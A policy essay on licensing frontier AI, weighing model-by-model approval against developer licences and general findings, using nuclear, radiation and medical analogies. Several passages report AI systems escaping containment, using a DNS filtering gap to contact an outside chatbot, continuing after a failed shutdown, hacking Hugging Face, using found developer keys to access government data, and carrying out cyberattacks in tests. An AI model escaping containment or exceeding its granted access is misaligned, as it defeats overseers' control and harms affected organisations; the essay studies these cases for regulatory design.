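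Salvador accepts much of this. *Certified Safe* lists choosing requirements and designing reliable experiments among the plan's main difficulties, and warns that very specific requirements can miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety. Salvador therefore suggests that the first certification bases should rely more on general principles, and that regulators should add exact tests as they learn. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, and they think better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of the problems.

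Weak tests are a poor argument for approving models in bulk, because officials who can't tell whether a model they have studied for months is safe know even less about models nobody has built yet. Weak tests do support refusing more individual models or a whole class. People who expect tests to find most dangers can be comfortable with a decision on each model, but those who think the worst dangers won't show up until it is too late have good reason to want the broader ban.

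### When the money is already spent

A review before release comes after the developer has paid to train the model. Salvador put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million, and expected a single model to cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held.

Even a fair regulator can give different answers before and after that spending. For example, a hypothetical model might cost $1 billion to train, bring $3 billion in benefits, and do an expected $2.5 billion of harm. Before training, the benefits fall $500 million short of the combined cost and harm, so the company shouldn't build it. After training, the $1 billion is gone whatever the regulator decides. Release would now do $500 million more good than harm, so the regulator should approve it. Halfway through the run, with $500 million left to spend, the benefits equal the remaining cost plus the harm. An English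 court accepted this way of counting in 2001, in a case about a finished nuclear fuel plant.

The company can work this out too, so it will start the run expecting approval at the end. A series of correct decisions to release models can therefore produce an industry that, as a whole, fails the same test.

Salvador's Training Authorization requires a decision before the company spends money on a training run. The board then has only forecasts to go on, and these are weakest for the sudden gains in ability that matter most. Checkpoints during training give the board more evidence, but stopping saves less money at each later checkpoint.

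Requiring a licence to release a model can also discourage a company from building a dangerous one. A company that expects to earn $3 billion from releasing a model that costs $1 billion will train it only if it puts the chance of approval above one in three. For this to work, the regulator must be willing to refuse a finished model, which is much harder when it weighs benefits against harms for each model than when it applies fixed requirements. The FAA, for example, can decide whether an aircraft's emergency lights last ten minutes without considering how much the maker has invested.

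A refusal also wastes less money than the company spent on training. The company keeps its data centres and what its researchers have learned, and may be able to retrain the model until it passes. The company may also keep using the refused model internally, which reduces its losses but makes the refusal a weaker safeguard for people relying on it.

### Harm before release

Salvador's main reason for approving models before training is that a finished model amounts to a computer file, which can be stolen. The thief would be in nearly the same position as if they had trained the model, and wouldn't have to wait for a licence to use it. Accidents can also happen before release. A rule that applied only to release would not have covered the safety exercise in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

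In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). The groups also complain that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Salvador's deployment card could cover internal use, since the plan lets requirements vary with where a company intends to use its model. This would be hard to enforce, because a company can use a model internally without anyone outside noticing. Salvador counts this among the plan's biggest challenges.

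People who prefer to regulate only release can reply that most misuse requires access, and release gives access to millions of people. Officials also have far better evidence by the time a model is released. Salvador allows for a regime that first requires approval before sale and later adds approval before training, when models become more attractive to thieves. That order made more sense in 2024 than it does now, after a summer in which models broke out of their developers' tests.

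### Taking the other models for granted

Deciding model by model also makes it easy to approve each one on the grounds that rivals already offer something similar. The July text of the FRONTIER Act may encourage this argument, because it requires a judgment on whether a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. A developer could claim that its model contributes nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

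Salvador's certification basis offers a partial answer, since its requirements need not depend on what competitors have released. A regulator could require that every new model give no useful help with making a nerve agent, even if three models already on sale do. To be consistent, the regulator would also have to recall those three, which it could do only if the law gave it power over models released before the licensing system began.

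## What counts as one model, and the case for licensing developers instead

A regulator that approves models one at a time has to know what counts as a separate model. If GPT-6.2 Astra is only a version of GPT-6 Astra, an approval for GPT-6 Astra might cover it too, but if it is a new model, OpenAI needs a second decision. The regulator can't rely on version numbers to tell, since companies choose them as they like.

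### One model, followed through

Suppose a company needs approval for each model it builds, and plans the 400-billion-parameter model used earlier to explain training compute.

Pre-training, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is the easiest step to count because it has a start date, a budget, and a clear need for a decision before it begins.

The company saves checkpoints during the training run. Each is a working model that somebody could steal, but it would be absurd to decide separately on hundreds of nearly identical files, so the approval for the run has to cover them.

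Reinforcement learning then adds 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator has good reason to review the model again at this stage, because the added training could turn a model that can describe a cyberattack into one that can carry it out.

After release, a law firm fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of contracts. Someone else obtains the weights and fine-tunes them on 10 million tokens of helpful answers to dangerous requests, to try to undo the model's refusals. Each fine-tuning run takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the original training. The contracts version doesn't need a government decision, but the other may be the most dangerous version in existence.

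Another company distils the model into a smaller one with 20 billion parameters. The small model has different weights and a different owner, but many of its abilities come from the large one.

Finally, a start-up gives the original model a web browser and a way to run code, and sets a hundred copies to work together. Without further training, this agent system can do things that a single copy in a chat window can't. Heim and Koessler note that there is no common distinction between a model and a system. They count the weights and source code as the model and everything beyond them as the system, so by their definition the start-up has built a new system around the original model.

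### The European Union's answers

The EU AI Act doesn't require permission to build a model, but it gives developers duties for each one, so the European Commission had to decide what counts as a model. It published its answers in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

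The Commission reads "model" broadly. It treats everything the original developer does from the start of the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model. The developer's checkpoints and reinforcement learning therefore don't create new models. The Commission takes this approach because developers keep distilling, compressing and merging their models, which makes it hard to draw clear lines between them.

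Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects modifiers to cross this line only in exceptional circumstances. Apart from a small robotics model, the heaviest fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 used about 14 per cent of the pre-training compute.

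Whether further training creates a new model can therefore depend on who does it. The reinforcement learning in the example used 44 per cent as much compute as pre-training. It creates no new model when the original company does it, but an outside company that had done the same training on the pre-trained model would have passed the one-third threshold and become responsible for a model of its own.

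This is a sensible way to divide duties. The European Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. The same approach makes less sense for deciding whether a model should exist, since the resulting weights are equally dangerous either way.

The version without refusals also falls short of the one-third test by a factor of several hundred thousand. The Commission would presumably reply that the original developer should have anticipated this. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, developers test whether their safeguards survive attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. That works for a company that keeps its weights private, but a company that has already published them can do little about a bad result.

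Distillation gets the most generous treatment, because a developer need not count the compute used to train the larger model. Training the 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the large model generated a trillion of those tokens privately for this purpose, that adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which does count. The total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and it excludes the 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model.

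### Reopening an assessment without a new model

The Code handles the later steps better, because its requirements don't depend on a new model appearing. Independent experts drafted the part on large-scale risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs up sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update it when something materially undermines that explanation. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer can all do this. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the result.

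Even without such a change, a company updates the reports on its most capable released models every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

To use that last exemption for a particular risk, the company picks a reference model it knows well. The new model must create no materially different way for the harm to happen, and must score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. No other known reason may suggest that the risk has grown. A model that passes doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or assess the new model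 in full.

A model already on the market when the Code appeared can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Britain's existing radiation practices also get easier treatment because they came first.

These rules leave several cases open. If a company merges two models, the European Commission tells it to add up their compute but doesn't specify which model's lifecycle the merged model continues. It is also unclear whether a second huge pre-training run that starts from old weights produces a new model. The answer can matter a great deal because models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and this grace period covers their whole lifecycle. Read literally, the rules would allow a company to keep training an old model and release a far more capable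 version under the old deadline.

The rules for models also don't fully cover the start-up's agent system, although the Act has separate rules for AI systems. Building the agent system involved no training, so it doesn't count towards the one-third line. The original developer has to account only for other companies' software that it can reasonably foresee.

### How many decisions a year

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks. A developer that kept this up would release about 30 a year. The number of review teams a regulator needs is roughly

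T = dmr / w

where d is the number of developers, m is the number of models each releases in a year, r is the working days needed for one review, and w is the working days in a year. The formula assumes that a team reviews one model at a time and that releases arrive evenly.

The European Commission's experts expected the Code's safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The table is based on 220 working days a year. Its last column uses a six-month review, which is at the fast end of the FDA's review times for new drugs.

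| Assumed developers and releases | Reviews a year | Teams, at 20 working days each | Teams, at six months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 developers, 4 models each | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 developers, 10 models each | 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 10 developers, 30 models each | 300 | 27 | 150 |
| 15 developers, 30 models each | 450 | 41 | 225 |

At ten people per team, 27 teams would need 270 reviewers. The Code's experts wanted the Commission's whole AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Ten teams of ten could complete 110 reviews a year, enough for each of ten developers to release a model roughly every five weeks.

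Google DeepMind's autumn was probably unusual, and other companies may release fewer models. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But the table leaves out models that companies use only internally, and a law that required approval before training as well as before release would roughly double the number of decisions.

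More staff would not remove the delay for each model. At Google DeepMind's autumn pace of one new model every 12 days, two more would be waiting before a four-week review of the first ended.

A broad definition of a model would save a regulator work only on releases without materially new abilities. If all four Google models came from one pre-training run, the EU would count them as a single model, and at that ratio a regulator facing 300 releases a year might have only 75 models to decide on. But under the Code, a version with materially new abilities needs a new assessment even if it counts as the same model.

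### Making the company the unit

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that lawmakers should mostly stop trying to define the model and instead write frontier AI laws that apply to large developers and cover all their risky activities. If such a law required a permit, the permit would be a developer licence, like the charter in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The closest equivalent in radiation protection is the authorisation that a company needs for its own operation, which comes after the government has justified the practice.

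They argue in part that the definitions will get harder to write. Training runs routinely fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so a law based on compute has to specify whether the repeated work counts. A model might go on learning after release, which would blur the line between training and use. A model above the threshold might also invent a better design, which its developer then uses to train a more efficient model below the threshold. Lawmakers could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would look for definitions that exempted their models.

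Their stronger argument concerns dangers that no review of a single model would find. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or hire a saboteur. The company might also own a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own review, but the two could be dangerous together.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous biology, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). This is a good example of a failure by a company. A regulator could have tested the main model and its classifiers thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the problem was that nobody had switched the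 classifiers on.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. Approving each drug makes sense because what its maker does after producing it seldom makes it riskier. Bad management at a bank can quickly make a safe product risky, so governments supervise the bank. AI models are more like the bank's products, since their safety depends on monitoring and security that the developer has to maintain every day.

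Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also suggest variants based on compute spending alone, or on either kind of spending. A hybrid would cover the whole company once it had trained one model using 10^26 FLOP or $100 million of compute. They expect spending triggers to need updating less often than technical ones, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

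They deliberately leave open what a covered company would have to do. It might only have to publish information, or it might have to undergo inspections and hold an operating licence, as a nuclear power station does. A recent proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, would bind all frontier developers to the rules of an industry body, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court.

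Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or offering to customers. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

### Anthropic's reports by period

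Anthropic already does something similar voluntarily under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. In early February 2026, it published a sabotage risk report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and introduced Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

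Anthropic has to produce a report every three to six months. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the report also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Anthropic has to assess both the overall risk and the risk its models add, and give its reasons for going ahead. If ten developers reported this often, a regulator would receive 20 to 40 reports a year instead of up to 300 applications, though each report would take much longer to read.

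According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the 186-page August 2026 report covers two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff were already using the more capable one heavily. A regulator that reviewed models only before release would not yet have looked at either. After several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models will tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low".

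Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule, but much of the evidence in them still comes from particular models. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) separates Mythos 5 and the stronger successor from the company's other models. Anthropic also still publishes a system card when it releases a major model, and the May 2026 version of its policy, 3.3, provides for updates between reports when a particular model changes the risks.

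Nobody outside Anthropic has to approve a report before the company continues. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic largely judges its own progress, and that its rewritten policy dropped an implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. They still welcome the reports, especially the coverage of internal models. A government could require the same reports and keep the power to stop the company, which Anthropic's policy doesn't give to any outsider.

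### A sound company with a dangerous model

The comparison with banks is weak because a well-run bank can make up for a terrible loan with profits from its other loans, while a developer can't make up for one catastrophic model with ten safe ones. Good management also doesn't rule out nasty surprises. Williams and Freund know of no frontier company besides Anthropic that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, yet SC Media reports that Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

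Ball and Ramakrishnan would reply that supervising a company includes looking at its models. They accept requirements about particular models as part of a wider set of rules, and the disclosures they propose between reports are meant to catch a sudden jump in ability. A stricter government could make the company wait for consent at that point. Officials would still have to judge whether a jump was substantial, which is as hard as before, but they could focus on what the model can do without deciding whether it was new.

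Developer licences are also awkward to enforce. Withdrawing one may cut off every hospital and business that uses the company's models, so the company can reasonably doubt that the regulator would ever do it. The regulator would need lesser penalties, such as a ban on new training runs while existing models stay in service, which would hurt the company without punishing its customers.

### Small and new developers

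A company could train several large models in a year and stay below a $1 billion threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so 14 runs would fit under the threshold. Salaries and failed experiments would reduce that number, but a careful company could still afford one or two.

The sample law deals fairly well with rich newcomers, because it counts planned spending. A start-up that raised $5 billion and meant to spend $2 billion of it on research this year would be covered before it had trained anything. A company might still split its research between subsidiaries to keep each one under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

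They find it much harder to deal with dangerous abilities that spread to cheap models. They argue that frontier developers would still need supervision, because the newest risks would appear in their models first. If only a few smaller firms could build a certain kind of dangerous model, a second set of company rules might cover them. If the abilities spread further, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". They want heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and worry that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

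The hybrid trigger would cover a company from its first run of 10^26 FLOP, however little it spent on everything else. It would still not cover the company that distilled the 20-billion-parameter model, whose 2 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million at 2024 prices. If the small model had kept a dangerous ability, the government would need a rule based on the ability itself to cover that model.

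## Deciding first on the class and then on the model

A government can combine generic and individual decisions. In radiation protection, questions common to all cases are settled once, and the doctor judges whatever depends on the patient. For frontier AI, the government would first rule on questions whose answers hold for many models, then conduct a shorter review of what is different about each one.

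### From patients to models

The three medical levels (radiation in medicine, a type of procedure, one patient) translate to AI fairly easily on paper.

| Level in medicine | Closest match in AI | Example of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Using radiation at all | Developing frontier models at all | Companies may develop frontier models |
| A defined procedure for a defined purpose | A type of training or use, within stated limits | Companies may train models to write and run code if the models can't reach the internet |
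| One patient | One model or training run | This company may start this run |

At the middle level, ICRP judges a procedure together with its purpose, a factor missing from compute thresholds and capability classes. A government could likewise allow a kind of training for one purpose, under certain conditions, and forbid it otherwise.

The comparison is weaker on who bears the risk. The woman with chest pain receives both the dose and the diagnosis, so her doctor can weigh one against the other for her, and she can say no. If a company trains a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients share the risk and may gain very little. Nobody at the company is in the doctor's position either, because the company makes money if the run goes ahead. ICRP has not settled such conflicts for radiation. The mandate of its task group on justification covers how to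 balance individual rights against the common good, and who should make the final decision.

Dose limits for workers and the public apply however much other people benefit. Patients have no such limits, so an AI scheme that copied only the medical levels would lack this protection. It would need an equivalent, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model causes mass deaths, which a company couldn't exceed by promising a bigger benefit.

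Doctors also know far more before they decide. By the time a radiologist considers one patient, thousands of others have had the same scan, and the radiologist can look at this patient's symptoms and history. A frontier model doesn't exist before training, so the nearest thing to examining the patient is to try a smaller run first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at smaller scale. Because a small run may not reveal a sudden gain in ability at larger scale, the decision on each model has to come in stages, with separate approval to start a run, to continue it and to use the result.

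Finally, a wrongly approved scan harms one person. A hospital that wrongly approves one scan in 20 gives each of those patients a small dose of radiation they didn't need. A regulator with the same error rate for models that could cause a catastrophe might be unable to correct its first mistake.

European doctors can occasionally justify an individual radiation exposure even if that type of exposure fails the general test. An AI regulator should not be able to approve a model that the general rules forbid, though it should be able to refuse one that they allow. A company that thinks a prohibition is mistaken should have to get it changed for everyone.

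### How the nuclear regulator sorts its questions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a new reactor's safety and environmental effects before licensing it. Much of this work is the same from one reactor to the next. In a rule that took effect in May 2026, the NRC (2026) therefore sorted 119 environmental issues by whether one analysis could cover many reactors. It concluded that one analysis could do so for 100 of the issues but not for 17, and it left two undecided.

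For each of the 100 issues, the NRC set limits on the reactor and its site within which the harm would be small. The limits cover features such as building height, water use, noise and the size of nearby rivers or lakes. An applicant that shows its project is within the limits for an issue can rely on the general finding. If a reactor would be too noisy, the NRC analyses the noise for that project and can still use the general findings on everything else.

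The 17 remaining issues depend on facts that aren't known until there is a particular project. For example, the NRC has to consult wildlife agencies about the endangered species near each site, and it can't judge how warm cooling water will affect fish without knowing where the water goes and what lives there. The NRC also assesses cumulative impacts in each individual review.

The NRC first wrote the scheme for "advanced" reactors. In 2024 the commissioners told their staff to open it to any new reactor that fits the limits, so nobody has to argue about which designs are advanced. An AI regulator could avoid some arguments about the word "frontier" in the same way, by publishing a finding that holds for any model that scores below set levels on tests of hacking and biology and is trained at a site with specified security measures.

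The treatment of severe accidents is a less reassuring precedent. The draft left them to individual review. After public comments, the NRC moved them to the general list, relying partly on its existing analysis of older plants, but it refused to apply that analysis to every new design without adapting it. The NRC could draw on decades of work on reactor accidents. Nobody has comparable evidence on how a frontier model might cause a catastrophe, so that question belongs in the individual review for now.

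The two undecided issues concern the health effects of electromagnetic fields. The science is uncertain, and applicants don't have to submit anything on them. That is tolerable because studies have found no consistent evidence of harm. The same approach would work poorly for an open question in AI, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because a regulator would be approving models without requiring evidence on the question it understood least.

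Sorting questions centrally also makes it easy to remove them from every review at once. Two of the draft's 122 issues concerned environmental justice, meaning whether poor or minority communities suffer more of the harm. The NRC dropped both after a change of policy under President Trump, and no new reactor's environmental review will now cover them.

### Parliament decides once, the regulator for each patient

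British law on mitochondrial donation separates a moral decision from a medical one. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors combine the parents' main DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her own children.

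The UK Parliament first decided whether mitochondrial donation should be allowed at all. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords followed by 280 to 48. The regulations allow two techniques, one used before fertilisation and the other after. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the fertility regulator, then licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017.

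The authority must also approve each patient. It asks whether the woman's eggs are at particular risk of carrying the faults, and whether a child who had them would be at significant risk of serious disease. It doesn't ask again whether children should have DNA from three people. Voters and their representatives have already debated that question, and a committee of specialists considering one family would be poorly suited to debate it again.

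This is a closer parallel to AI than an X-ray is, because the child bears much of the risk and can't consent. It also suggests that elected politicians should decide whether anyone may build a machine that people can't switch off, and evaluators should assess what a particular model can do.

By July 2025, however, the authority had approved only 35 patients, and the Newcastle team had reported eight births. At four or five approvals a year, the authority has plenty of time for each one, but an AI regulator might face hundreds. Doctors can also test a woman's mitochondrial DNA before they treat her. The regulations specify the techniques, so adding a third would require new regulations. That is manageable for a rare treatment but would hardly work for AI training methods.

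### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that should have been offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address lookup system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot while working on a research question. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

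Only one model had escaped, but OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* records that the halt lasted until 1 October., Suspending them all makes sense if other runs depended on the same sort of filtering, since the next model might find the same gap. OpenAI had to answer the general question of whether its containment worked before it could let any of those runs continue.

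OpenAI also made a separate decision about the model. TechSpot reports that OpenAI will not resume training this model even with the containment repaired, and plans a fresh run with better alignment, meaning more work on making the model behave as intended. OpenAI needed both decisions because the escape was evidence about both the filter and the model. Ending only this run would have left the others exposed, and only repairing the filter would have kept a model that had already looked for a way out.

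OpenAI had used a similar sequence in July, after its agents hacked Hugging Face. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed more changes. OpenAI defined the group by what the runs could do, so a model with no access to tools could keep running.

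The company sets some of its permanent safeguards by capability. Reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools need its new monitoring if the model is at least as capable as Sol. The strictest security applies to work with Astra and with models specialised in cybersecurity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a good reason not to require it for everything.

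A repaired filter would not have fixed every problem reported that month. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that had legitimate access to the web but went beyond their instructions. Some used developer keys they had found to get government data, and others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. These are failures of behaviour, so checking for them requires testing the models.

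OpenAI has since turned the lessons of the halt into general rules. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should not be allowed to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents.

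Applied to AI more widely, the NRC's way of sorting might look like this:

| Question | Where to settle it | What would reopen a general answer |
|---|---|---|
| May AI carry out AI research without people? | Once, for all developers | Strong new evidence about whether people can control the results |
| Does this type of containment hold? | Once for each design, up to a tested level of hacking ability | An escape, or a model above that level |
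| Can thieves reach the stored weights? | Once for each site | A break-in, or a change to the site |
| What dangerous things can the model do? | For each model | |
| Does the model try to get round its instructions? | For each model, and again during training | |

The limit on hacking ability in the second row matters because containment that holds one model may not hold one that is better at hacking. OpenAI similarly doubts that safety arguments for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before.

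### When a general answer is worth the trouble

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) when it is worth settling a question in advance. A rule might forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour, whereas a standard might forbid driving at an excessive speed. The rule takes lawmakers more effort because they have to decide beforehand what speed is too fast. Under the standard, drivers and courts have to work that out each time. Rules therefore save effort overall when similar cases come up often. If a combination of circumstances will arise only once or twice, it takes less effort to wait and judge it then.

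Put as a sum, a general answer saves effort when

n > F / (s − r)

where n is the number of cases it will cover, F is the cost of settling the question once, s is the cost of working it out from scratch for one case, and r is the cost of checking that a case fits the general answer.

For example, with invented numbers, a regulator might need 40 staff-months to settle whether a type of containment works. Checking that a run fits the finding takes half a staff-month, while a full analysis takes three. The general finding saves as much staff time as it took after 16 runs, and a regulator reviewing 100 runs a year would reach that point in about two months. But if better hackers made the finding useless after only ten runs, the regulator would have spent 45 staff-months instead of 30.

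Reactors change slowly enough for general findings to save money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects 45 applications in ten years and estimates that its general findings could save itself and the applicants up to $37.7 million, or about $840,000 an application. AI has far more cases to decide, but they stay similar for a much shorter time. General findings should therefore work best for the parts of AI development that change least, such as the security of a building, and worst for the abilities of the newest models.

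Kaplow was comparing law made before people act with law made afterwards. A regulator that examines each run before it starts also acts in advance, but his point about repeated work still applies. He also counts the harm done by wrong answers, which for AI can matter much more than staff time. If a general finding is wrong, the mistake affects every model that relies on it. If one shared review has a one in ten chance of missing a flaw that five companies share, five fully independent reviews would all miss it only once in 100,000 times. Real reviewers use the same tests and have many of the same blind spots, so separate reviews would help much less than that. A regulator should still use some of the time it saves to try to prove its general findings wrong. OpenAI does something like this by having its strongest models continually try to break its containment.

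### Prohibitions with licences underneath

ControlAI, the group that drafted the British bill on superintelligence, combined general and individual decisions in its October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*. The plan would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years. It would also prohibit AI that can break out of its environment and AI that improves other AI. A developer couldn't get a licence for any of these, however good its safeguards.

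Other powerful AI would need separate licences for training a model, extending a trained model to major new uses, and running a large data centre. In a separate brief for governments, ControlAI sets the threshold for a training licence at 10^25 FLOP, so the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need one. The regulator would make sure models were safe "before, during, and after development", and would use benchmarks of general intelligence as well as compute to decide which companies to regulate. The British version of the brief would give this job to the AI Security Institute, which is currently an advisory body.

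If a company wanted to train that model, the regulator would first ask whether the result was likely to have a prohibited ability, and if so, would refuse the application. Otherwise, it would examine the company's plans and decide whether to grant a licence. A company that later wanted to give the trained model a major new role would have to apply again, even without further training. This requirement would cover some of what the EU's definition of a model misses, such as the start-up's agent system.

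The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also combines a ban with licences for AI below the banned level, but its ban is permanent. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour explain why ControlAI opposes a broader measure, a ban on new American data centres. They argue that it doesn't address the danger directly and would still allow companies to build dangerous AI.

This approach is weakest when a licensed training run develops a prohibited ability partway through. In an emergency, the authorities could call on the developer or the owner of the computers to shut the model down. A reader commenting on the summary of *A Narrow Path* worried that a company would hesitate because of the cost, and suggested that the regulator hold the switch and pay damages if it used the switch needlessly. OpenAI's delay in September had a different cause, a shutdown mechanism that didn't work,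 so whoever holds the switch would also have to test it.

The prohibitions would be harder to introduce now than in 2024. Developers already use models to improve other models, and several models have broken out of test environments. A government that adopted the plan today would have to decide what to do about systems that companies rely on every day.

### Reopening a general decision

In Britain, a radiation practice can be reviewed when there is new evidence about its benefits, its harms or the alternatives, and all three grounds make sense for AI. Evidence about alternatives is easy to overlook. A government might approve large general-purpose models for drug research and later find that small specialised ones do the work as well with much less risk. The case for the large models would then be weaker, even though they would be no more dangerous than before.

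Under American nuclear law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also revisit a general finding for one project without changing the rule. It analyses the issue afresh for that project if "new and significant information" undermines the finding there. Otherwise, opponents of a reactor can't dispute a general finding during the reactor's licensing unless the commissioners grant a waiver, though anyone may petition to change the rule. When one commenter called this too restrictive, the NRC replied that applicants and its own staff must look for new information in every case. AI companies would hold much of the equivalent information about AI, so a general finding would be unsafe without a duty to report evidence against it.

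The NRC also intends to review its findings every ten years. At the latest rate METR has measured, the length of software tasks that models can complete would double about 33 times in that period. An AI regulator would need to review its findings every few months, and some events should reopen a finding immediately, such as a model exceeding the limits or the failure of a safeguard that several models share.

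Somebody must also decide what happens during the review. An existing British radiation practice can continue while ministers consider the evidence, but OpenAI stopped first and investigated afterwards. OpenAI's approach is better when a shared safeguard fails, because nobody can recall an escaped model, and a short halt does little harm by comparison. Evidence that the benefits are smaller than expected is less urgent, and development could continue during the review. A prohibition that a company wants lifted should stay in place until the review ends.

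A fixed term such as the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* gives companies fewer chances to lobby for a ban's removal. But it could also commit a government to the ban for years after good evidence would have justified lifting it, or end the ban while the danger is as great as ever. A long term with a demanding process for early review would reduce the first problem, and requiring a new vote before the ban could lapse would solve the second.

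Reopening a finding also affects models that have already passed. If a type of containment turns out to leak, the regulator must stop the runs that depend on it, while a released model that no longer needs the containment can stay in use. The regulator can identify those runs quickly only if each approval lists the general findings it was based on.

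## Whether risks accepted one at a time add up to too much

Supporters of model-by-model decisions can accept a general rule about containment, and supporters of a general decision can accept tests of each model, but they disagree much more about total risk. A regulator could find the risk of each of fifty training runs acceptable and approve them all without asking whether their combined risk is acceptable.

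### Fifty small risks

Suppose each training run has a chance p of leading to a catastrophe, including anything the finished model does later. Suppose too that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chances for another. Each run ends well with a chance of 1 − p, and n runs all end well with a chance of (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

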